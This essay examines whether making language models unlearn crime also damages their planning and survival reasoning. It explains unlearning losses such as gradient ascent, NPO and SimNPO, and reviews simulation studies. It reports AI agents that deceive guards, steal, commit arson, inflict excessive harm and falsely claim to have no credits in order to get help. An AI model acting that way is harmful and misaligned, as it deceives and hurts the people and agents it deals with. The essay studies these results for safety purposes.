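# Does unlearning a harmful concept also damage planning and survival reasoning?

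## What unlearning is and what the question asks

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer uses, chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Developers use it on models that have learned things they should not have, such as the steps for making a nerve agent, a private person's address or long passages of a copyrighted novel. It can also weaken abilities the developer meant to keep, which is called collateral loss. This is a particular worry when the target is a whole kind of conduct, such as crime, because planning a crime uses skills that people also need for lawful activities.

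*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town whose AI residents constantly lose energy, die when it reaches zero, and need credits to recharge. They can earn credits by pitching their achievements to their peers, or steal them, which is illegal. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn crime and then puts it in this town. The model should no longer steal, but can it still work out that its energy will last until Thursday, that its peers vote on Wednesday, and that it needs something to pitch by then? Akkil and colleagues ran commercial models as their makers supply them, so the unlearned resident is hypothetical, but the worry applies to any model that has to look after itself while it works.

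The question is whether unlearning damages two abilities. Survival reasoning means noticing what one needs to keep going, such as energy or money, and acting in time to get it. Long-horizon planning means choosing and carrying out many steps that depend on one another to reach a distant goal. The town requires both, and other simulations link them even more closely. In *The Energy Society* (2026), generating any text uses up some of an agent's energy, so even deliberating about how to survive depletes its reserve.

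### Weights, activations and agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data that adapts a finished model to some purpose. Much unlearning is a form of fine-tuning, though its purpose is unusual.

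Activations are the numbers the network computes while turning a particular input into an output. They change with every word, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

A language model's knowledge of a concept such as "theft" is spread across many parameters, with no explicit place of storage. This makes specific information hard to change or remove after training, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). Two or more concepts or tasks may also use the same weights or pattern of activations, which is then called a shared representation. Entanglement is the degree to which the material to forget and the material to keep rely on shared representations.

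An AI agent is a model that acts in a repeating loop. Software describes the situation to the model, the model picks an action (walk home, recharge, send a message), and the software carries it out and reports what happened. Bengio and colleagues stress that an agent uses tools and pursues goals with little or no human oversight. The loop matters here because errors accumulate in it. If an agent becomes slightly worse at ordering steps, it acts on a bad first step and must continue from the result, whereas a chatbot with the same weakness only gives a slightly worse answer.

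### Forget sets, retain sets and the model that never learned

An unlearning method usually uses a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. The method changes the model's weights so that it does badly on the forget set and about as well as before on the retain set.

Which abilities survive unlearning depends a good deal on the retain set, the material chosen to represent what the model should keep. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set both when they removed dangerous knowledge and when they removed toxic language. This kind of choice is common and reasonable for protecting general fluency, but encyclopedia articles contain few plans, and almost none in which somebody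 has to act before a resource runs out. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that one widely used method protects only the kinds of harmless activation sampled by the retain data. A model given only encyclopedia text to retain is not directly trained to preserve planning.

To judge the result one would like to compare it with a retain-only model, meaning a model trained on the material to keep and never on the material to forget. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, build the whole definition of unlearning on this comparison. Write *D* for all the training data, *F* for the forget set and *R* for what is left of *D* without *F*. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Let $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ stand for the spread of models that training on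 *R* alone would yield, and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ for the spread that the unlearning procedure yields. Unlearning is exact when the two are equal, and approximate when

$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \le \tau$$

for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance τ. The distance may concern the weights themselves or only the models' behaviour.

Yoon and colleagues accept that, under this definition, proper unlearning must remove even a general ability if the model learned it from the forget set and a model trained without that set would lack it. For example, a model may have learned some of its planning from heist novels and court reports. If unlearning crime removes the planning ability that came only from those texts, it has succeeded by this standard, even though the model is now worse at planning. That loss is probably small, because models also learn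 to order steps from recipes, travel guides and project plans, all of which a retain-only model would have read. "Damage" can therefore mean a fall below the original model or a fall below the retain-only model, and the two can differ.

The strict definition seldom fits safety requests in practice. Nobody can list the documents from which a model learned to commit fraud, and Xu and colleagues note that facts and capabilities may derive from unknown records. Retraining a leading model just for comparison also usually costs too much, so Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller retraining study or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for work that aims at equivalence with retraining. Most of the safety literature uses the word more broadly, for any change to a trained model that removes chosen knowledge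 or behaviour, and only this broader sense covers a request to unlearn crime.

Such a request is concept-level unlearning, which targets a whole idea or kind of conduct instead of a list of facts or documents. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget bomb-making must lose only the step-by-step instructions or a wide area of chemistry as well. This can't be settled from a dataset, so somebody has to decide where the concept's boundary lies. The decision is hardest for dual-use concepts, such as encryption and chemical synthesis, which have both harmful and legitimate uses. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, contains 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign uses of the same concept, covering 68 concepts, and compares unlearned models with a retain-only reference. Crime as a whole is hardly dual-use, but many of its components are, such as watching a building, winning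 a stranger's trust, and working out when someone will be away.

### Why developers use it, and what else they could do

The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy. In many places, people have a legal right to have information about them erased, but erasing it from a database doesn't remove it from a model that has memorised it. Xu and colleagues mention a €15 million fine that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which was later overturned in court. The second motive is copyright, which raises the same problem. Xu and colleagues mention newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged use of their articles. The third motive is to remove hazardous knowledge, especially about biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

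Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most promising of these uses, because the target is a set of specific, identifiable data points. Hazardous capabilities are harder to unlearn, because a model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical may reconstruct it from harmless chemistry that it still has. A developer who wants to prevent this must also remove some of the harmless chemistry, which is a collateral loss, so more thorough unlearning is less selective. The size of this tradeoff will vary with the concept, and Barez and colleagues give reasons for expecting it but don't measure it.

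Refusal training, a common alternative to unlearning, teaches a model to decline certain requests. The ability no longer shows in the model's behaviour but remains in its weights, which is called suppression. A cleverly worded prompt or a little further fine-tuning can bring it out again. Many methods described as unlearning also turn out only to suppress. Yoon and colleagues note that paraphrased questions, small amounts of fine-tuning and even routine compression of the weights have brought back supposedly forgotten material.

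A developer can instead filter the training data, removing the unwanted text before training so that the model never learns from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning those capabilities through later fine-tuning as the usual methods applied after training. It also reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning withstands only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. However, filtering requires the developer to know before training what to leave out, and changing that choice later requires another training run. The question about planning also applies to filtering, because a filtered model is in effect a retain-only model and will lack whatever only the filtered text could have taught it.

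Much of the vocabulary of unlearning concerns datasets because of the field's early history. Cao and Yang in 2015, and Bourtoule and colleagues in 2021, used unlearning to remove the influence of particular training data without full retraining. In 2023, entrants in a public competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, still had to make a program that estimated people's ages forget some of the photographs it had been trained on. The same year, Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter world from a language model, and safety researchers began to argue for removing dangerous capabilities. In 2024, Li and colleagues published WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that became the standard test for such work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that these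 methods often fail to remove a capability robustly and may have side effects on knowledge worth keeping.

### Knowledge, skill and disposition

"Make the model forget crime" can mean at least three things, and each puts different neighbours at risk.

Unlearning a harmful concept can mean removing knowledge, such as how a particular fraud works or which locks open easily. This risks damaging other knowledge in the same field, such as chemistry when the target is bomb-making, or some of what a locksmith knows when the target is burglary. Less obviously, it also risks damaging the ability to recognise the crime when somebody else commits it. For example, a resident of the simulated town that has lost the concept of theft will be poor at guarding its own credits.

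Unlearning can also mean removing a skill, a procedure that a model can apply to new material, such as putting steps in order, estimating how long a supply will last, or predicting what another person will do. Removing a skill may affect tasks on very different subjects. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained without permission on another model's worked mathematical reasoning. Blocking the model from repeating those solutions leaves its general improvement in mathematics in place. Removing that improvement would also make it worse at unrelated problems. Likewise, if unlearning crime removes the skill of ordering steps, the model should also get worse at planning errands and budgets.

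The last possible target is a disposition, meaning what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction when they define alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions. A model may know how to steal and be able to, but never do it. An agent's unwanted tendency may lie in a sequence of actions that are each harmless on their own. In *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, Shi and Wang (2026) imagine a household agent that has learned, while fetching an alarm clock, to run the microwave to smuggle out a hidden object. The agent still needs to be able to run a microwave for legitimate kitchen tasks.

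Unlearning a disposition might weaken related dispositions while leaving the model's skills intact. For example, a crude penalty on theft might also make a model less ready to take the initiative or bargain. In a town where residents constantly lose energy, a passive resident would die even if it still knew how to survive. This is a conjecture, but it can be tested.

Atil and colleagues offer some evidence that the distinction between knowledge and tendency is real. In four openly available models of seven to eight billion parameters, an unlearning objective designed for hazardous knowledge cut toxicity by only 2–3% when they reused it against toxic language. An objective they built to target the activation patterns associated with toxicity in several layers cut it by 6–24%. Toxic language is a simpler tendency than theft, which takes a plan, so we cannot infer from these figures how the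 removal of a criminal disposition would go. Barez and colleagues hold that a model's values emerge from its broader knowledge and capabilities, and that removing selected knowledge cannot reliably change them.

A developer who wants a law-abiding resident would presumably remove the disposition, perhaps some of the knowledge, and none of the skill. This is difficult because the forget set mixes all three. A heist story contains facts about alarms, a well-ordered plan and a person who decides to steal, all in the same sentences, and it isn't obvious how a method that pushes the model away from the story could remove only what the developer wants removed.

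### Three questions that experiments can answer

Whether unlearning a harmful concept damages planning and survival reasoning depends on three narrower questions.

1. Do the harmful and the lawful tasks share skills?
2. Does the model store those skills in shared form?
3. Does a given unlearning method damage the shared part?

Answering the question about tasks doesn't require access to a model. One can break a theft and a lawful errand into steps and see which steps appear in both.

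Even if two tasks require the same skill, a network may have learned it twice and stored it separately for each. Researchers test this by disrupting particular components and checking which tasks get worse. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) did this in three fairly small models. They found that the effects of hazardous capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity are concentrated in a limited set of components, and that removing one capability interfered little with the others. This suggests that narrow unlearning may be possible, but virology and hacking have less in common than stealing credits and earning them, so the result may not extend to that case.

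*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that unconstrained updates in dual-use fields alter shared representations and make the model forget harmless related material too. *PreUnlearn* (2026) examines how forgetting one thing affects knowledge of another, and whether the effect can be predicted. It also criticizes most studies for reporting a total score or a few checks made after unlearning. A total score can stay nearly flat while one of the abilities it measures drops sharply, and few of the usual totals include much planning.

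Unlearning theft damages planning through shared skills only if the answer to all three questions is yes. If theft and lawful provision had no skills in common, a drop in planning after unlearning would have another cause, most likely a method so imprecise that it made the model worse at everything. If they share skills but the model keeps a separate copy for each, a precise method could remove only the copy used for theft. Even if the model keeps one copy, the skill may survive a method that cuts only its link to criminal use.

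The answers may also differ between concepts. *ConceptGuard* tested four unlearning methods on four models, and how well they separated harmful from benign use depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. Crime covers acts as different as forging invoices and arson, so unlearning some parts of it may damage useful skills while unlearning others does not.

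## What criminal and lawful plans have in common

A thief and an honest shopper may want the same thing and take many of the same steps to get it. Knowing which parts of a criminal plan are themselves criminal helps us judge which other abilities unlearning theft might damage.

### A theft and a lawful search for supplies

Someone whose household has three days of food left could steal food from a neighbour's storeroom or look for a lawful source, such as a shop they can afford, a charity, or a farmer who gives potatoes in exchange for a day's work. The table lists the sub-tasks in each plan.

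| Sub-task | In the theft | In the lawful search | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a goal | Notice that the food will run out and decide how much to get | The same | Both |
| Locate a resource | Work out who has food and where they keep it | Work out who has food and on what terms they would part with it | Both |
| Order the steps | Arrive after the owner leaves and finish before they return | Get the money first, then arrive while the shop is open | Both |
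| Predict other people | Guess when the owner will be out and how a witness would react | Guess when the owner will be in and what would persuade them | Both |
| Recover from failure | Try another source or another day | The same | Both |
| Override the owner's wishes | Take the food without consent | Not needed | Theft only |
| Avoid detection and blame | Stay unseen and mislead anyone who asks | Not needed | Theft only |
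| Reach an agreement | Not needed | Ask, bargain and keep one's side of the deal | Lawful search only |

All five general planning steps appear in both plans. The thief and the customer both have to work out the owner's routine, although the thief wants to arrive when the owner is out and the customer when the owner is in.

It is hard to find a skill that only a thief would miss. Only two rows belong to the theft alone, the willingness to take someone else's property and the ability to avoid detection. The first is a disposition and hardly a skill, since carrying a stolen sack of rice takes the same ability as carrying your own. Avoiding detection does take skill, but people also use it to hide savings from burglars, keep a confidence or plan a surprise party. Theft can also require specific knowledge, such as how to get past a lock, but locksmiths have that too.

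Other crimes overlap with lawful plans to different degrees. A punch thrown in anger takes almost no planning, so a model could presumably unlearn it and still keep most of what it needs to plan errands. Fraud overlaps with lawful plans even more than theft does, because a swindler also has to ask, bargain and seem to keep a promise.

The table compares only tasks, so it can't show whether a model stores a shared skill once or keeps a separate copy for each use.

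### How well models plan crimes

In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models plan and carry out crimes in a text-based simulation. They wrote 40 tasks covering 14 criminal objectives, from theft and smuggling to kidnapping and riot. The tasks are set in 11 places, including a hospital, a prison, a ship and a shopping mall. Each place has about 16 connected locations and seven other characters, some of them guards or police.

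The model that plays the criminal leads a team of up to four and sees only what is near its members. Each turn, it updates its notes and plan, then picks one action. A second model judges whether the action is feasible and assigns probabilities to a handful of outcomes, and the software draws one at random. A third model then updates the world and determines how the other characters respond. Guards may investigate, raise the alarm and arrest the team. A run ends when the model completes the crime or fails critically, after 60 turns, or after 30 consecutive turns without progress.

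The forms the criminal model must fill in fit the table above quite well. Before acting, it must summarise what has happened, draw lessons from failures, and either keep or change its plan. Then it must state what information it lacks, how the action might fail and how long it will take. A mountain rescue team could use nearly the same form. The judge makes eight checks, such as whether the people and objects exist, whether there is enough time, and whether the person acting has the necessary skill. Only the check on whether the action breaks rules or triggers security has much to do with crime.

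This is evidence of what Tang and colleagues thought a crime requires, and it matches a breakdown made for another purpose fairly well. But because all 40 tasks are crimes, it isn't evidence that the models drew on the same skills they would use for lawful work. Pairing each task with a similar lawful one would help a lot. For example, researchers could ask the same models to collect a patient's belongings from the same hospital, with permission, and check whether the models that did well on the burglary task also did well on this one.

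Five human volunteers attempted the tasks under the same rules, with up to three people per task, and together they solved 19 of the 40. The models completed between 14.2% and 70.8% of their runs. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a task counted as solved if any volunteer solved it, while the models' figures average over single attempts. Tang and colleagues included the volunteers mainly to show that the tasks were possible.

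The models were most sophisticated when dealing with people. Two language models rated every run from 1 to 5 on deception, teamwork, covering tracks and technical means. Qwen3-Max, which earned the most top ratings, reached level 5 for deception in 25.2% of its runs and for teamwork in 16.7%, but for technical means in only 3.3%. No model reached level 5 for technical means more often, although every place had surveillance systems that a model could try to hack.

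I take this to be awkward news for anyone who hopes to unlearn crime cleanly. 

Deceiving a guard and dividing work among a team both depend on predicting what other people know and will do, and people constantly make such predictions in lawful life. Most of this behaviour would remain if only technical know-how were removed. Unlearning would have to damage social skills to remove whatever made these crimes work.

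Models can differ a good deal in how harmfully they act without differing much in how competently they act. Tang and colleagues counted the runs in which a model used more force or did more damage than its objective required, for example by hurting someone during a theft. This happened in 133 of 960 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose workable actions about equally often, but Haiku did excessive harm in 18.3% of its runs and Sonnet in 5.0%. Across all eight models, excessive harm had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how well individual actions went. The differences in harm came from the models' original training, though, and the results don't show that unlearning could produce them.

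### Deceiving people and catching deceivers

Predicting people also has a defensive use, because someone guarding a storeroom has to think about what thieves might do. *PRISON* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested both the criminal and the defensive use. The researchers adapted 60 scenarios from ten crime films, changing names and places until none of the models could recognise the film. Each of eight models then played the criminal in a five-turn dialogue, writing private thoughts as well as spoken replies.

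GPT-4o, which could see the whole scenario and the private thoughts, labelled each spoken sentence for five criminal traits:

- false statements
- frame-ups, which use false evidence to blame an innocent person
- psychological manipulation
- emotional disguise, which means faking feelings to hide one's intentions
- moral disengagement, which means making excuses for immoral acts

Two human annotators reviewed a fifth of the labels and found 91.6% of those accurate. In every model, more than half of the sentences showed at least one trait. Explicit instructions to do something criminal raised that share by only about five percentage points in most models.

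These figures measure a tendency more than an ability. Tang and colleagues point out that the crime in these dialogues can neither succeed nor fail, so a good plan earns a model no more credit than a bad one. The share of GPT-4o's sentences that were criminal fell from 60% to 36% over five turns, and its abilities can hardly have declined that fast. In the conference version of *PRISON*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) define criminal potential as a risk of producing harmful behaviour such as deception and blame-shifting. Most of the tasks in the table's shared rows, including finding a resource and ordering the steps, play little part in such behaviour.

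For the detective role, each model saw only part of the scenario and none of the private thoughts, and had to label the spoken sentences. On average, its labels matched the reference 44% of the time. This is well above random guessing, because an answer counted only if it was right about all five traits, which allow 32 combinations. Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better at criminal behaviour than at detecting it. That conclusion is shaky, since it compares how often models do something with how often they answer correctly, and the detectives had less information than the labeller.

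In their data, models that showed fewer criminal traits tended to detect them more accurately, with a correlation of −0.776. A model with a weak tendency to deceive therefore needn't be bad at spotting deceivers, and a resident of a simulated town could in principle be both honest and hard to rob. But the correlation comes from only eight models, and the safety training that made some of them more honest may also have taught them what dishonesty looks like. Unlearning that erased the concept of deception could instead make a model worse at detecting it.

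### Whether criminal ability rises with general ability

Neither study shows that more capable models make better criminals, although one would expect this if criminal plans consist mostly of general skills. Wu and colleagues found no observable relationship between a model's capability and the traits it expressed. GPT-4o expressed them about 15 percentage points less often than the older and weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, while Qwen2.5-Max expressed them about 10 points more often than the weaker Qwen2.5-72B.

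The results from Tang and colleagues are just as untidy. The table's first column of figures gives the average probability that an action would at least partly succeed, based on the median of four judges' estimates. The next gives the share of runs in which the model completed the crime, and the last gives the share with excessive harm.

| Model | Action at least partly succeeds | Crime completed | Excessive harm |
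|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 30.0% | 20.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.2% | 62.2% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.0% | 42.5% | 7.5% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 79.9% | 70.8% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 76.4% | 59.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.4% | 35.0% | 23.3% |

Models that did better on single actions did not tend to complete more crimes. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two measures is zero. Sonnet is the larger and generally stronger of the two Claude models, yet it completed less than a quarter as many crimes as Haiku. GPT-5 also completed far fewer crimes than the older GPT-4.1.

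The data are too weak to show that crime needs special skills that general ability doesn't supply, mainly because they don't separate ability from willingness. Sonnet's individual actions went about as well as Haiku's, so it may have kept choosing safe actions and put off the decisive ones, or it may have planned too slowly for a 60-turn limit. Tang and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

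The completion rates come only from simulations that Doubao 1.6 refereed, and Doubao 1.6 also has the highest completion rate. Tang and colleagues looked for favouritism in the judging of single actions and found none, but that doesn't rule it out over whole runs. All eight models were strong models of 2025, and a relationship with general ability would be easier to see if the group included some weak ones. Neither study compared its results with a separate score for general ability, so we can say only that these data don't show criminal ability rising with it.

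### Five versions of the same town

In the studies above, the model had a criminal role and no honest alternative. *Emergence World*, the simulated town whose residents must keep recharging, offers both criminal and honest options. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with ten residents. The copies had the same ten roles, the same rules, more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools (actions the software could carry out for residents), and differed only in the underlying model. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

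According to their instructions, residents lose energy, measured from 0 to 100, faster if they only talk or watch. They can recharge only at home, which costs credits, and each starts with three. Every few days the residents gather at Victory Arch, pitch their recent achievements and vote on who deserves a grant. The town's constitution disqualifies any pitch without evidence, such as a published blog post or a record of working code. To win a grant honestly, a resident therefore has to finish a piece of work before the gathering, keep the proof, attend and persuade the others. Residents can also give each other credits.

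Stealing is much simpler. The thief stands near the victim and uses one tool, which takes all the victim's credits, up to ten. The software then moves the thief home, where residents recharge. Residents don't need to search for a victim, because their instructions list where everyone is and roughly how many credits each person has. The thief can't hide the crime, because the victim and anyone nearby will know who did it.

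So in this town, getting credits honestly takes more planning than stealing them. If unlearning theft also slightly damaged the planning of the resident imagined at the start, that resident would lose the easy way of getting credits and become worse at the hard way.

The outcomes were very different. The crime figures, which Akkil and colleagues published in their online account of the study, are counts of successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

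| Town | Crimes | Residents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, with all dead after about 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, with all dead within 7 days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

Crime and survival had no consistent relationship in these towns. One town with no crime survived, but another with almost none died out. The Gemini and Grok towns had similar crime rates but opposite outcomes. Gemini's residents committed about 4.6 crimes each per day, and all of them survived. Grok's residents committed at least that many while they lasted, and all of them died.

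Part of the reason may be that most crimes in the town have nothing to do with staying alive. Only theft earns credits. Burning down a building earns none, and punching someone can raise a resident's influence, which is a separate need. Akkil and colleagues' breakdown of the mixed town by resident lists 237 violations, including just 24 thefts. Two residents running on Gemini committed 216 of the 237. The total in the table is much higher, at 352, so the counts are best treated as rough.

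The number of survivors is also an imperfect measure, because residents can die when the others vote to remove them as well as when they run out of energy. In the mixed town, a resident called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, so its death wasn't caused by a failure to count credits. Akkil and colleagues describe the death as voluntary self-termination.

### What the GPT-5-mini town can tell us

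At first glance, the GPT-5-mini town looks like what a developer might fear from unlearning. Its residents hardly ever broke the law, and they were all dead within a week. Akkil and colleagues report that the residents failed to take the actions they needed to survive. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* for *Fortune*, wrote that they forgot to prioritize their own survival.

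But none of the models had undergone unlearning, and there was no earlier version of GPT-5-mini that stole more and lived longer. Testing the effect of unlearning would require comparing a model with an unlearned copy of itself in the same town. Akkil and colleagues compared models from four companies, and these models differ in size, training data and safety training. They chose cheaper versions, and the Grok model was a variant that doesn't reason at length before answering. Any of these differences could have determined which agents survived.

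General inactivity fits the GPT-5-mini results better. Only 23.5% of the buildings had visits from at least three residents, compared with 64.7% in the Grok town, which died out sooner. The GPT-5-mini residents published 12 posts, while Claude's published 249, and they never voted on a proposal. Residents who barely act will commit few crimes and will also fail to earn credits, so inactivity could account for both the low crime and the deaths without either explaining the other.

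What happens to a resident also depends on its neighbours. Grants depend on votes, so a resident could plan sensibly and still run out of credits if the other nine did nothing. Neighbours also affect crime: when Grok's residents lived in the mixed town, violations fell from 4.6% of their actions to 0.4%, with no change to the model. A single resident's outcome in such a town is therefore weak evidence about its own reasoning.

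The results may also partly reflect chance, and Akkil and colleagues make no causal claims about the models. They ran each set-up several times and say the overall pattern held, but they report figures from only one representative run per town, so readers can't tell how much the death toll varied between runs.

The ten residents of the Claude town lived through 15 days without a punch, a theft or a fire, so survival in this world doesn't require crime as the study counts it. That doesn't show that a model could safely lose the concept of theft, because Claude's residents were still able to steal. In the mixed town, a Claude resident called Kade stole twice from a neighbour who had burned down Kade's home. The Claude town's clean record therefore reflects what Claude tended to do, whereas an unlearned model might also lack the knowledge or skill to steal.

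Akkil and colleagues checked residents' messages in the Claude town against the record of credits and found 18 in which a resident pleaded for help and falsely claimed to have no credits left. Many were the same claim sent to several neighbours. The crime count leaves these messages out, but getting money by lying about one's needs is close to what most people would call fraud. A developer who used unlearning to remove crime might well want to remove this behaviour too, but a resident that really has run out of credits needs to send almost exactly the same message.

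## How unlearning methods change a model

A developer who wants a model to unlearn theft has to turn that wish into a number that training can reduce, called a loss. In most unlearning methods the loss has one part for the forget set and one for the retain set. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write it in this general form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big]$$

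Here θ stands for the model's weights, *F* for the forget set and *R* for the retain set. Each example has a prompt *x* and a response *y*, and 𝔼 is the average over a set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly on what it should forget, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when it does well on what it should keep. λ ≥ 0 is the weight on the retain loss.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the software takes a few examples and computes the gradient, which lists how a slight change in each adjustable weight would affect the loss. It then moves each of those weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

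### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Ordinary training raises the probability of the text in its examples, and gradient ascent lowers it. If $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response *y* after prompt *x*, the forget loss is

$$\ell_f = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the *t*-th token (a word or piece of a word), $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to that token. The usual retain loss is the same expression with a minus sign, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, so the model goes on learning the retain set in the ordinary way. Neither term restricts which weights may change.

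Suppose the forget set contains the sentence "He waited until the owner left, then took the cash." Given the text up to "owner", the model assigns each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For simplicity, suppose only three words are possible: "left" (50%), "slept" (30%) and "returned" (20%).

If one step of gradient ascent acts directly on the scores, with a step size of 1, the score of the word in the text falls by one minus its probability, here 0.5, and each other word's score rises by that other word's own probability. "Left" drops to 32%. A second step takes it to 14% and brings "slept", which is just as useful to a thief, up to 57%.

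The same thing happens at every other word of the sentence, including "until" and "then", which only put the events in order. A real step also changes the scores only by adjusting the weights that produce them, and the model uses many of those weights for other sentences too.

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used gradient ascent to make language models forget particular passages, and found little or no loss of general ability in the larger ones. However, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent without a retain term soon destroyed the model's general usefulness and left it producing gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

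The two results conflict less than they appear to. Jang and colleagues made only a few updates, and counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had not been trained on. They too found that forgetting many passages at once did substantial damage, which they could reduce by working through the passages in smaller groups. A forget set for a concept as broad as crime would be large, so the result showing more damage is probably the better guide to the effects of unlearning it.

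The three-word example shows why the model collapses. The first step pushed the score of "left" down by 0.5 and the second by 0.68, and the push approaches 1 as the word's probability approaches zero. A word that the model has already stopped predicting is therefore pushed down the most. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the training never finishes on its own. Developers can stop it early, but Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

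Adding the retain term helps a good deal. In one test by Fan and colleagues, gradient ascent alone lowered a general usefulness score from 0.62 to zero, but with the retain term the score fell only to 0.56.

### NPO and SimNPO

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. They adapted it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training models on people's preferences. DPO uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely, both relative to the original model. NPO treats each forget example as a rejected response and has no preferred one. Its forget loss is

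$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model gave to the response and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta}}$$

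At the start the two models are identical, so *w* is 1. With β set to 1, *w* falls to 0.18 when the probability the model assigns to the sentence about the thief drops to a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 when it drops to a hundredth. As β approaches zero, the weakening disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, whereas with NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number.

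Negative preference optimization (NPO) needs the forget set, the original model's probabilities and, in practice, a retain set. Like gradient ascent, it can change any weight. Afterwards, the model tends to give fluent but wrong answers to questions about the forgotten material.

Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as usefulness, though forgetting had worsened again by a weight of 5. They guess that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while the forget term removes the facts. They tested this on short questions about invented authors. If the same division held for plans, a model asked for a burglary plan would write a tidy list of steps that didn't work. But the ability to order steps might not count as form, in which case the retain term might not preserve it.

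Fan and colleagues object to using the original model as the yardstick. NPO pushes every forget example away from its starting probability, even if the model barely remembered it. And because *w* is close to 1 for every example at the start, the early stage of NPO is nearly plain gradient ascent, and much of the damage to usefulness happens then. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model and uses the average log-probability per token:

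$$\ell_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in the response, and σ is the function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Setting the margin γ above zero makes the forgetting stricter, but Fan and colleagues normally leave it at zero. SimNPO uses the same inputs as NPO except for the original model's probabilities, and it too may change any weight. On questions about the invented authors, SimNPO's responses were closer than NPO's to those of a retain-only model, and NPO sometimes produced repetitive text.

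SimNPO divides by response length, so it gives each word of a long response less weight than each word of a short one. Fan and colleagues justify this with evidence that long answers are easier to unlearn. Criminal plans are long, so SimNPO would give each of their steps relatively little weight. That might spare some planning ability, or it might leave the plan in place, and we can't tell which from the experiments on invented authors.

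### Representation misdirection

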